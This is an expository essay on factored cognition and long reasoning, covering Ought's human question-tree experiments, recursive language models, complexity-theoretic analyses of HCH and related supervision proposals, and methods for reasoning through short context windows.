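One worker who splits a question badly can ruin every answer above it in the tree. Ought addressed this by keeping workspaces open for editing. Each workspace starts with an empty answer, and successive workers each make one small improvement or pass. If an answer changes, the system marks as stale the workspace that used it, so that another worker will look at it again. Changes spread through the tree only along links that the system tracks.

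Something has to choose which workspace to show next, and no worker sees more than one. Ought thought that going through them all repeatedly might be enough in theory, though choosing the order more carefully could save a lot of work. It also considered letting workers inspect the whole tree of workspaces as data, to find failures that nobody could see from a single workspace. But the workers would have to understand a large tree in small pieces, which already requires much of the ability that the tree is supposed to give them.

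Normally, a worker reads a workspace and decides what to do next, such as asking a sub-question. In meta-execution, a second tree of workers makes that decision, starting from a question like "What should a worker who sees #1 do next?" Someone who expands #1 may find "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and #2 may expand to "the word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5". A decision that took one person a minute now takes many people, but none of them needs to read the original question. This also limits each worker's exposure to harmful text.

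### How to avoid most of the work

These trees would take far too much work if workers had to carry out every step. Lazy evaluation, a technique from programming, avoids this by computing or reading something only when someone needs it. A worker asked for a summary of a 40-chapter book can reply with 40 pointers, one for each chapter's summary. Each summary is written only when someone expands its pointer, so if the reader expands only the pointer for chapter 3, the other 39 summaries are never written.

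Caching means storing an answer and reusing it when the same question comes up again. Pointers make caching much more powerful. A worker who never expanded a pointer can't have been influenced by its contents, so the same answer works whatever the contents are. For example, a worker who has to count "the list with first item #1 and remaining items #2" can ask how many items are in #2 and add one. The system can reuse those steps for a shopping list or a telephone directory. Once it has also stored the answer for an empty list and can add one by itself, it can count any list without a person.

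Derek Elkins, a programmer at Ought, tested this with a prototype called Affable. Ought (2018) reports that he worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by answering questions by hand. The system could then use the stored steps to evaluate every later expression, including ones that run forever.

Caching would help much less with a question such as whether a letter is sarcastic, because someone has to read the letter and the answer applies only to that letter. Caching saves the most work on bookkeeping and the least on judgement, which is the part that Christiano's critics doubt people can divide.

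### A million sentences, ten at a time

Suppose a group has to answer questions about an archive of a million sentences, and each reader can take in only ten. In the first layer, 100,000 readers each reduce ten sentences to one. The next layer needs 10,000 readers for those summaries, and the layers after that need 1,000, 100, 10 and one. That makes 111,111 readers in six layers.

The question is "Who crossed the bridge at dawn?" Sentence 870,112 reads "A man with a torn pocket crossed the bridge at dawn." Sentence 12,345 reads "At dinner the doctor tore his coat pocket on a nail." Anyone who saw both sentences would suspect the doctor.

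The two sentences are in different tenths of the archive, so they can only be combined at the top level, after each has gone through five rounds of summary. The reader of sentence 870,112 knows the question and reports that a man crossed the bridge, but a later summarizer leaves out the detail about the pocket to save space. The reader of sentence 12,345 sees a dinner with no mention of a bridge and reports nothing relevant. The group therefore answers "an unnamed man".

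Now suppose every summary includes pointers to the ten items it was made from. The top reader wants to know more about the man and expands the relevant pointer at each layer. After five expansions they reach the original sentence and learn about the pocket. They can then ask "Who tore a pocket?" down the tree, and this time the reader of sentence 12,345 knows what to report. The second pass needs at most another 111,111 readers, and a program that searches for the word "pocket" might replace nearly all of them.

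The pointer worked because the group could tell from one sentence what to look for in the other. If neither sentence had contained anything distinctive, the group might have had to consider every pair, and a million sentences make about 500 billion pairs. Vaniver's chess player, who notices that two distant traps are alike, faces this harder problem.

### Ought's experiments with trees of people

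Ought built two prototypes in 2018. Mosaic, a web app by Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, let people create trees of questions and answers with pointers. Patchwork, by Ben Weinstein-Raun, ran from the command line and added automation and proper support for several users. Ought later thought it should perhaps have worked out the concepts in something like Patchwork before building Mosaic.

Late that year, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic with seven to ten people each. They worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so it finished only a few.

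Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that the sessions had reached the really difficult part. The short time limit had made people frantic, so Ought planned to limit text instead, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. It also added "oracles", people with the full background who answered the less interesting sub-questions directly.

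In March 2019 Ought switched from having groups produce answers to having them judge answers, partly because the trees had grown so large. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who could read at most 650 characters and had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and the other trying to mislead the judge. The experts could say anything, but they could not misquote the review or lie about where a quotation came from. If the judge asked a follow-up question, a new judge had to decide which expert's reply to believe.

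These trees grew large too. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced a final answer. Ought had hoped good strategies would emerge as people played, but they mostly didn't. Ought also hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably.

In a later experiment on claims about films, Ought (2020) found that judges who saw no supporting argument did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judges did better when they evaluated one or two layers of argument step by step. But they disagreed so much about individual steps that the results depended on how the researchers combined the votes.

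These experiments show that dividing even an easy reading task among people hurts performance a lot. They provide little evidence about whether a group can understand something that none of its members could, because any participant could have read the whole text and answered alone.

### Language models that call themselves

Language models are much cheaper to consult than people, and they can write the program that consults them. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a set-up in which a model never receives its full input directly.

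1. The system stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the text is, shows it a short opening and explains how to get at the rest.
2. The model writes code to search the text, split it or print parts of it.
3. The code can also send any part to another call of a model and store the reply in a new variable.
4. The model sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints, then writes more code.
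5. The process ends when the model stores a final answer.

The variable works as a pointer, and printing part of it is like expanding the pointer. Many earlier agents could also call copies of themselves, but they had to write out each request. A recursive language model can instead write a short loop that sends a separate request for each of 10,000 passages.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, which has a window of 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. One task was to answer questions about large collections of code. Another, BrowseComp-Plus, required combining facts from a few of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model had to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. The questions in OOLONG-Pairs were about pairs of entries, so the work grew with the square of the list's length. In the table, "depth" is the number of levels of sub-calls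 allowed. At depth 0, the model could run code but not make sub-calls.

| Method | Code | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 reading directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 (input too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
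| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

Scores are out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets. The compaction runs used a still smaller model, GPT-5-nano, to write the summaries, which may have lowered their scores.

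Lazy evaluation can save money, as the BrowseComp-Plus results show. Zhang and colleagues estimated that reading all the documents once with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75. The depth-1 system cost $0.99 on average because it used code to narrow the search and left many documents unread. Sub-calls added little here. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when it had the documents in a file.

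GPT-5 scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs even though the whole text fits easily in its context window, so missing information can't explain the score. The model failed to work through the pairs. With code it could do so systematically, and sub-calls could also judge the meaning of each entry separately. OpenCode scored only 4.8 on the same task.

Recursion also helped with long reasoning. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on one another, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% overall when it answered directly and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to break problems down, the recursive model reached 32.0% in mathematics and 65.6% overall, so it could follow a way of dividing the work that it often didn't find by itself.

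### Failures and follow-ups in 2026

Deeper recursion often made weaker models perform worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 on OOLONG at depth 1 and 26.0 at depth 2, because it often made mistakes in its code and the sub-calls repeated them. Without a warning in its instructions, it would also make thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested the method on two other open models. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% reading directly, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0%, 42.1% and 33.7% in the same three conditions. The zero is misleading because the model had found answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. On a simple search for a phrase hidden in a long text, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 100% to 85% and then 70%, while the average time rose from 3.6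 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. Each condition had only 20 questions, so small differences mean little.

In one of its mistakes, DeepSeek answered from its training instead of from the text it had access to. Asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text, it replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are unusually stable.

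*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) questions whether recursion is responsible for the gains. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, a model that wrote programs to examine the text and revised them after reflection, without sub-calls, could outperform the recursive version in less time. This fits the small difference between depth 0 and depth 1 on BrowseComp-Plus, but fits less well with OOLONG, where sub-calls raised GPT-5's score by 20 points. Depth may matter more in theory, since *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that deep recursion can do more than summarising, while recursion to a fixed depth cannot.

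Keeping sub-calls separate may also help models learn. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on the same worked solutions, showing one the complete solution so far and the other only the current sub-problem. On problems like those in training, the models that saw the solution so far caught up once they had enough data. But they collapsed on solutions only modestly longer than those in training, while the models that saw only the sub-problem stayed accurate on much longer ones. A model that sees the solution so far can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier number that happened to equal the final answer in the training problems. Showing it only the sub-problem prevents this by keeping the earlier number out of view.

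*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) showed that models can learn to delegate. RLM-27B, a model trained to do so, averaged 58.5 on eight sets of long tasks, up from 46.1 before this training, and needed about a third as many turns. When given four tasks in a row, with each correct answer unlocking the next, it finished all four 55.2% of the time. Further training to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself raised that rate to 77.5%. A hint to do this, without the further training, lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

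This is good evidence that a group can handle a much larger job when the input to each call is familiar. But the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, study examples of each kind of task and work out how to split it. They then trained RLM-27B on synthetic tasks designed around those strategies. RLM-27B learned to apply known ways of dividing work, which is easier than finding one for a subject nobody understands.

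### Holding a pointer to a concept

Weaker models gain little from pointers until they learn to use them. In the November study, Qwen3-30B averaged 22.6 when it read the inputs directly and 15.3 when it handled them as a recursive model. Training on synthetic tasks raised the recursive average to 25.0.

Concepts are a further difficulty. One of Christiano's one-day authors can hold a pointer to the Ricci tensor, pass it to a colleague and ask whether it is zero in empty space. If they expand it, they find a definition in terms of other things they don't know. Suppose each definition contains three unfamiliar terms and it takes six levels to reach ordinary algebra. The author then has to read 1,092 definitions, which takes 91 hours at five minutes each. Real definitions share many terms, so the true number would be smaller, but the author would still need practice to use what they had read.

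The author could leave the pointer closed and ask colleagues what to do with it. This works if the author already suspects that the Ricci tensor matters. But an expert can often tell that a concept applies even when nobody has mentioned it. The top reader of the archive understood what a torn pocket meant as soon as they saw the original sentence. An author who expands a pointer and finds a tensor equation has found the right material but still can't tell what to ask next.

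## What chains and trees of short computations can and cannot compute

An author who can't tell what to ask next can still follow a rule that gives the next step. A group of people who do only this can carry out any computation a computer can, however short their lives, though it may take an enormous number of steps.

The length of each worker's context is separate from whether the workers run in parallel. In a relay, workers with short contexts work one after another. A hundred physicists who each spend a career on a different problem work in parallel, and each has a very long context. If the steps of a problem must be done in sequence, extra workers won't speed it up, but a relay may still be able to solve it.

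### One step each on a stored tape

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. The machine is always in one of a few states. At each step, the rule for the current state and symbol specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state.

For example, a machine can add 1 to a binary number by starting at the right-hand digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves one cell to the left. If it reads 0 or an empty cell, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it produces 1010, then 1000, then 1100 (twelve).

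A different worker could carry out each of those three steps. Ought suggested storing the tape as a list in which each cell links to its two neighbours, so that a worker needs only the current cell, the state and the rules. The hand-off is as short after a billion steps as after one, and the time a worker needs to catch up doesn't grow.

A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose rules are written on its tape. Workers who know the rules of one universal machine can therefore run any program. If a computer could simulate a physicist's brain, a relay of workers who know no physics could simulate it too, and the simulated physicist could write the textbook on general relativity.

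This result settles very little about understanding, because somebody has to put the program on the tape. The workers could try every possible program, but there are about 10³⁰¹ 1,000-bit programs, and they would still need a way to recognise a good textbook. The result doesn't conflict with Christiano's proof that a group can't recover a random function hidden in someone's brain, since the values of that function aren't on the tape either.

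### Squaring a number a million times

If we start with 2 and repeatedly square the number and keep the remainder after dividing by 77, we get the sequence 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on. The third term is 25 because 16² = 256 = 3 × 77 + 25.

Writing out five terms shows that this sequence repeats. With a 600-digit number in place of 77, the sequence usually takes far too long to repeat for anyone to see it happen. Nobody knows a general shortcut for such numbers, so finding the millionth term takes a million squarings. Workers can share the arithmetic within one squaring, but they can't start the next until they have the result. Nearly all the serial depth of the problem comes from this chain of squarings.

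But someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the millionth term almost at once.

1. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the millionth term is the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.
2. By a theorem of Euler's, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. So all that matters about the exponent is its own remainder after dividing by 60.
3. From 2² onwards, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 4, 8, 16, 32, 4, 8 and so on when divided by 60. This pattern repeats every four powers, and a million is a multiple of four, so the remainder is the same as for 2⁴, which is 16.
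4. The answer is the remainder of 2¹⁶ after dividing by 77, which is 9.

If the factors of a 600-digit number are known, the same method replaces a trillion squarings with about 2,000. People can also share the work of looking for the factors by each testing different candidates. This is trivial for 77, but if the factors are two 300-digit primes, there are far too many candidates to test.

A problem can look serial only because the people working on it lack a concept, so you can't tell from the length of a calculation how much of it was necessary. Einstein had to work through a special case to reject an equation, but a student who knows the contracted Bianchi identity can reject it in a few lines.

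### Problems that parallel workers can speed up

Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, has a formal version of this distinction. The class P contains the problems that a single computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*³. The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve together in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

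Adding a list of numbers is in NC. If the list has 1,024 numbers, 512 workers can add them in pairs, 256 workers can add those results in pairs, and so on. The total is ready after ten rounds.

Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the parallel processors in turn. The standard conjecture is that some problems in P are not in NC, which would make them inherently serial. A proof that repeated squaring has no fast parallel method would confirm the conjecture.

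The P-complete problems are the strongest candidates for problems with no fast parallel solution. If any of them had one, every problem in P would. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, finding the output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. Even very simple systems can give rise to P-complete problems. In Rule 110, a row of black and white cells changes according to eight rules, and predicting the colour of one cell many steps later is P-complete.

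It can take a long time to find out whether a problem can be solved quickly in parallel. Suppose there are *n* men and *n* women, and a list of who is willing to date whom. The problem is to decide whether everyone can be paired with a willing partner. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a June 2026 proof that this problem has a fast parallel solution that makes no random choices, which had been an open question since the 1980s. Researchers already had fast parallel methods that relied on random choices, so the problem had never looked deeply serial.

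These classes describe how families of problems behave as the problems grow without limit. General relativity was a single discovery, so it doesn't belong to any of them. Liu and colleagues point out that even for a P-complete problem, a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice or give a good enough approximation.

### Guessing what happens in the middle

A tree of workers can sometimes replace a long sequence of steps by guessing its midpoint, a method Walter Savitch published in 1970. For example, a worker might be given two arrangements of a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame, and have to decide whether 16 moves are enough to get from one to the other. The worker guesses the halfway arrangement and asks two others whether eight moves are enough for each half. Those two guess midpoints of their own, and after four levels each question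 is about a single move, which is easy to check.

Each worker needs to look at no more than the start, the finish and one guess. A person doing the whole search one branch at a time would need to remember only about four guesses at once.

The method saves memory but takes far more time. From any starting arrangement, 181,440 arrangements are reachable. Each is a possible midpoint that leads to two more questions, so the four levels produce up to 362,880⁴ questions about single moves, or about 1.7 × 10²². Someone with a large notebook could instead list every arrangement reachable in one move, then in two, and so on, and would need at most 181,440 entries.

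The tree would be quick with enough workers to try all the guesses at once, because halving a million steps down to single steps takes only 20 levels. Mathematicians do something similar when they guess a lemma halfway to a theorem. One person can then try to prove the lemma while another tries to derive the theorem from it.

### How far HCH can reach

Following an earlier paper on debate between AI systems, Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses complexity classes to compare proposals for supervising AI. Hubinger assumes that the person supervising can solve exactly the problems in P, that the model can be arbitrarily powerful, and that training has made the model optimal. For HCH, this last assumption means the model answers exactly as the person would with the model's help.

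In Hubinger's terms, a proposal "accesses" a class if the person has a strategy that makes the optimal model answer every problem in the class correctly. The results in the table are lower bounds, so a proposal might access a larger class than the one listed.

| Arrangement | Class it reaches | Problems in that class |
|---|---|---|
| A model that imitates one person | P | Solvable in a number of steps limited by a power of *n* |
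| HCH without pointers, first proof | PSPACE | Solvable with an amount of memory limited by a power of *n* |
| HCH without pointers, later proof | EXP | Solvable in a number of steps limited by 2 to a power of *n* |
| HCH with pointers | R | Solvable by any program that always finishes |

In the first proof for HCH without pointers, every question contains the entire tape of a Turing machine. A worker carries out one step and asks a copy to continue from there. This works only while the tape is short enough to read.

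Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), avoids this limit by never writing out the tape. In a version a commenter had sketched, a worker might be asked what is in cell 900 after step 5,000. The worker asks what was in that cell one step earlier, where the head was, and what state the machine was in. Each of these questions leads to others about the step before, back to the start, where the input gives the answer. The questions mention only positions and times, so they stay short even when the tape is far too long for anyone to read. Position 2¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, takes only 1,001 binary digits to write.

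This repeats a lot of work. If every question leads to three more, a run of 1,000 steps ends in 3¹⁰⁰⁰ questions. Storing and reusing answers would avoid most of this work, since there are only about a million combinations of a cell and a step.

With pointers, each worker can carry out one step on a tape of any length, as in Ought's relay. HCH can then run any program that eventually stops, so it can solve every problem in R.

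Commenters disagreed about how these proofs bear on real systems. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so no real model could be optimal in Hubinger's sense. Safety arguments for these schemes usually depend on the model being optimal, so they wouldn't cover the models people train. The reply was that researchers would need guarantees that hold before training reaches the optimum. Hubinger described the proofs as something like analogies that help show how powerful the proposals are in theory.

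Another commenter pointed out that printing a proof of Fermat's last theorem is in P, because a program that already contains the proof can print it in a fixed time. Complexity classes measure how long a program takes to run, which excludes the years Wiles spent finding the proof. HCH's access to R is therefore little evidence that one-day authors can invent a theory they need but don't yet have.

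### Long computations in a small memory

Ought's relay limits what each worker sees, but the shared tape can grow very large. We can also limit total memory, including everything in storage. A computer can fill *t* cells of tape in *t* steps, and for fifty years the best general method for simulating such a run in less memory needed about *t*/log *t* cells. Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that about √(*t* log *t*) cells are enough. If we ignore constant factors, a run of a million steps needs about 4,500 cells instead of 50,000.

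The proof begins by cutting the run into blocks of *b* steps. The head can't travel far within a block, so each block's result depends only on the block just before it and the few that last changed the same parts of the tape. Williams arranged these dependencies as a tree, with the final block at the root, the blocks it depends on as its children, and so on down to the input. The same block can appear many times in the tree, which has up to about *t*/*b* levels.

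Finding the value at the root is called tree evaluation. The obvious method works up from the bottom and keeps partial results of size *b* at every level, which takes *t* cells in all and saves nothing. But in 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that lets all the levels share the same memory. It needs roughly

*b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*

cells. Larger blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. They balance when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*), which gives Williams's result.

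The sharing relies on algebra that lets a computer use memory that already holds something else. Suppose two cells hold 4 and 9, which other parts of the calculation need, and the computer wants to multiply 2 by 3. It can add 2 to the first cell and 3 to the second, and subtract them again later. At various moments the cells hold 6 and 12, 6 and 9, 4 and 12, and 4 and 9. Multiplying each pair and combining the results gives

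72 − 54 − 48 + 36 = 6,

which is 2 × 3. The 4 and 9 cancel out, and both are back in place at the end. Cook and Mertz's method uses a more elaborate version of this idea.

Williams's theorem is encouraging for a reasoner with no external storage, because it shows that a long computation doesn't need a correspondingly large memory. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) proves a similar bound directly for networks of logic gates, so even evaluating a circuit, the standard example of a serial problem, takes surprisingly little memory. Williams's theorem might also seem to solve the problem of wide state, since a reasoner could recompute partial results whenever it needed them.

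But the method is far too slow to use. The work at each node grows exponentially with the block size, so a run of a million steps would involve calculations on the scale of 2⁴⁵⁰⁰. Williams also notes that the procedure guarantees only the value at the root and that the values in between may become "scrambled", so a supervisor could not rely on reading them to check the partial results.

The theorem also depends on the head moving only one cell at a time. Williams couldn't extend it to all computers that can jump to any place in memory, because one block might then depend on very many earlier ones. It does cover machines whose jumps are easy to calculate in advance. A researcher who suddenly remembers an approach from three years ago is more like a machine with unpredictable jumps, although this is only an analogy. Results for machines that make random choices are also weaker so far. *Randomized,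 Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (November 2026) gives a bound of about 220,000 cells for a million steps.

### Why language models think in sequence

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so the serial depth of one pass doesn't grow with the length of the input. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single pass can't solve inherently serial problems in general, assuming that such problems exist.

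Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, gets around this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens goes through its layers 10,000 times in sequence.

According to the serial scaling hypothesis, many important problems in AI need more sequential computation, and adding parallel computation is not enough. Liu and colleagues collect experiments that support this. On four sets of mathematics problems, a model did better with one long chain of thought than with a vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. In a simulation of a walking robot, a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 units.

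Voting is a weak test of parallel work, though, because every voter attempts the whole problem and none uses another's results. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about a team that divides a problem well.

Working in many rounds doesn't always add serial depth either. Diffusion models, common in image generation, start from noise and refine it over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even unlimited steps can't solve a problem that needs more than a fixed serial depth. In practice, extra steps soon stop helping, and one diffusion language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem assumes a well-trained network with the standard training objective, so other methods of repeated refinement may do better.

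Liu and colleagues also use video to illustrate why a reasoner needs to track the current state. Suppose some balls roll behind a wall and keep colliding. A model that has kept their positions and speeds can easily work out the next moment, but one that has lost them has to replay every collision since the balls were last in view. Likewise, a worker in a relay who can't recover the current state from the notes has to repeat the steps that led to it.

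### Long reasoning through a short window

Chain of thought normally keeps everything the model has written, so the text eventually fills the context window. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small models to mark where each sub-problem starts and what its answer is. A program then deletes the working and keeps the answer. Sub-problems can contain other sub-problems, as in a tree of workers.

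One test was a version of Einstein's puzzle, in which clues such as "the green house is immediately to the right of the one who keeps birds" determine who lives in each of five houses and who owns the fish. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a model with 25 million parameters that deleted its finished work solved 97% of the puzzles. The same model with ordinary chain of thought solved 25%, which is close to guessing. Deleting finished work reduced the longest text from 151,192 tokens to 3,335.

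The comparison is a little one-sided because the researchers cut off any text that didn't fit in the window, and ordinary chain of thought needed far more room than the window allowed. They also wrote the algorithm that solved the training puzzles and marked what to delete. PENCIL shows that a model can learn when to delete text while solving a type of problem that people already know how to divide.

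Yang and colleagues also proved that if a Turing machine takes *T* steps and uses *S* cells of tape, some fixed transformer can simulate it by writing a number of tokens proportional to *T*, with a context window proportional to *S*. The transformer writes until its text is about twice as long as a summary of the current state, then replaces the text with the summary. If the summary takes 1,000 tokens, the transformer writes about 1,000 tokens of new work between summaries, so about half its output is summary. Summarising after every token would also keep the text short, but would require about 1,000 tokens of summary for each token of work.

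PENCIL can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE with a window limited by a power of the input's length, whereas ordinary chain of thought with that limit can solve only problems in P. Yang and colleagues similarly argued that ordinary chain of thought can't efficiently solve SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Their argument relied on the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI disproved that hypothesis in October 2026, in a paper that *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) cites. SAT could still need chains longer than any fixed power of the formula's size.

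*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, with no instructions about what to keep. The model reasons for 8,000 tokens. The system then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000, and the model continues. Rewarding correct answers teaches the model to write down, near the end of each window, what it will need later.

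They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason in this way for up to 24,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, it matched or beat a model trained to reason for the same length with all of its text in view. It also kept improving when allowed to reason for longer than in training, and solved some problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens. The other model stopped improving at about its training limit.

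Short windows also take less computation, because a transformer normally compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that training a model to think for about 95,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100 chip with the full text, and seven months with short windows. Larger models could work this way without extra training. With 16,000-token windows, GPT-OSS 120B solved 161 problems on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 159 when it kept all its reasoning.

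These results suggest that the state a reasoner needs for a competition problem is often small, even when the reasoning is long. Crosswords are harder to fit into a short window because the solver has to remember the grid and all the words found so far. The large models did about as well as with full memory on 7-by-7 crosswords, but worse on 14-by-14 ones, where the state can exceed what the system carries over. Aghajohari and colleagues didn't train models on this task, so training might close some of the gap.

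Other methods rely on compaction, in which the model summarizes its window. The summary can draw on anything in the window, but *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) reports that models struggle to retain important information over many rounds. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (November 2026) uses windows of 4,096 tokens and summaries of at most 512. For mathematics, the system keeps the first summary and up to seven of the latest, which limits their total length. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, it keeps every summary, so the total keeps growing and could reach nearly 13,000 tokens after 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

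Training on summaries can also teach a model to make up details. *InftyThink+* (2026) describes how this can happen when the training examples were written with access to more information than the model will have in use. The reasoning after a summary may then rely on a detail the summary left out, so the model learns to supply such details even when it has no basis for them.

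## Writing expertise down as a library of explicit concepts

If an expert's advantage lies in concepts built up over years, a group of short-context reasoners could try to write those concepts down in a concept library, a collection of definitions, methods and results that they look up by name. The library is meant to help with problems that nobody has started yet, whereas a summary of unfinished work mainly helps whoever picks up that problem next.

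### How a concept saves work

Suppose someone who has never heard of calculus wants the slope of the curve *y* = *x*² at *x* = 3. They can take a second point a small distance *h* further along and calculate the slope of the line through both points:

((3 + *h*)² − 3²)/*h* = 6 + *h*.

As *h* shrinks to zero, the slope approaches 6. The same method works for *y* = *x*⁵ − 4*x*³ + 7*x* at *x* = 2, but multiplying out the brackets gives

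39 + 56*h* + 36*h*² + 10*h*³ + *h*⁴,

and only then can *h* shrink and leave 39. Every new curve and every new point needs another calculation like this.

Mathematicians call the slope at each point the derivative of the curve. Once they have defined it, they can prove a few rules, such as that the derivative of *x*ⁿ is *nx*ⁿ⁻¹ and that each term of a sum can be treated separately. The derivative of the second curve is then 5*x*⁴ − 12*x*² + 7, which at *x* = 2 is 80 − 48 + 7 = 39. People who couldn't have proved the rules can still use them. Later definitions can also build on the name. For example, the recipe for the 40 coefficients in the equation for a falling body uses derivatives, and without the word it would have to repeat the argument about shrinking *h* for each one.

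Harth, who doubts that an HCH tree would be superintelligent, thinks that much of learning consists of hiding complexity in this way. He argued that an hour's thought about a chess position differs from a well-defined subproblem, such as how good a bishop move is, in the length of the result. An hour's thought produces many scattered insights that don't fit in a short note, but the verdict on the bishop move may be a single word, and the player can use it without knowing the lines of play behind it. He compared this to splitting a program of 900,000 lines into three parts that interact in only a few specified ways, so that each team has to understand only its own 300,000 lines and a short description of the rest.

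The savings multiply when definitions build on one another. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with written numbers in *Compression is all you need*. With only a symbol for one, writing 9,999 takes 9,999 symbols. Adding symbols for 10, 100 and 1,000 cuts this to 36, nine of each. They found a similar pattern in a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Definitions were about equally long at every level, but their length with every term spelled out roughly doubled with each level. Spelled out in full, the longest entry would take about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

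This helps a worker with a small window, who can read one definition at a time however advanced the subject is. But Aksenov and colleagues also proved that for arbitrary strings of symbols in which the order matters, even a fairly large stock of names shortens the text only by a constant factor. They concluded that the mathematics people value is the small part of all possible mathematics that compresses well. But people chose what went into the library, so this is weak evidence that an undiscovered theory would compress as well.

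A short definition can also mean little to its reader. In *Mathematical Education*, the mathematician William Thurston recalled realising in fifth grade that 134 divided by 29 is 134/29. To him, "134 divided by 29" had meant a chore, while 134/29 was an object that required no work. He told his father, who replied that the two expressions were just synonyms. Thurston thought that people who have mastered a concept find it very hard to remember what made it mysterious. If so, experts may be poor judges of what a library entry needs to explain.

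### What experts leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed that we know more than we can tell. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. The sociologist Harry Collins looked for this kind of knowledge in physics laboratories.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Anyone who had built a simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on staff from another laboratory.

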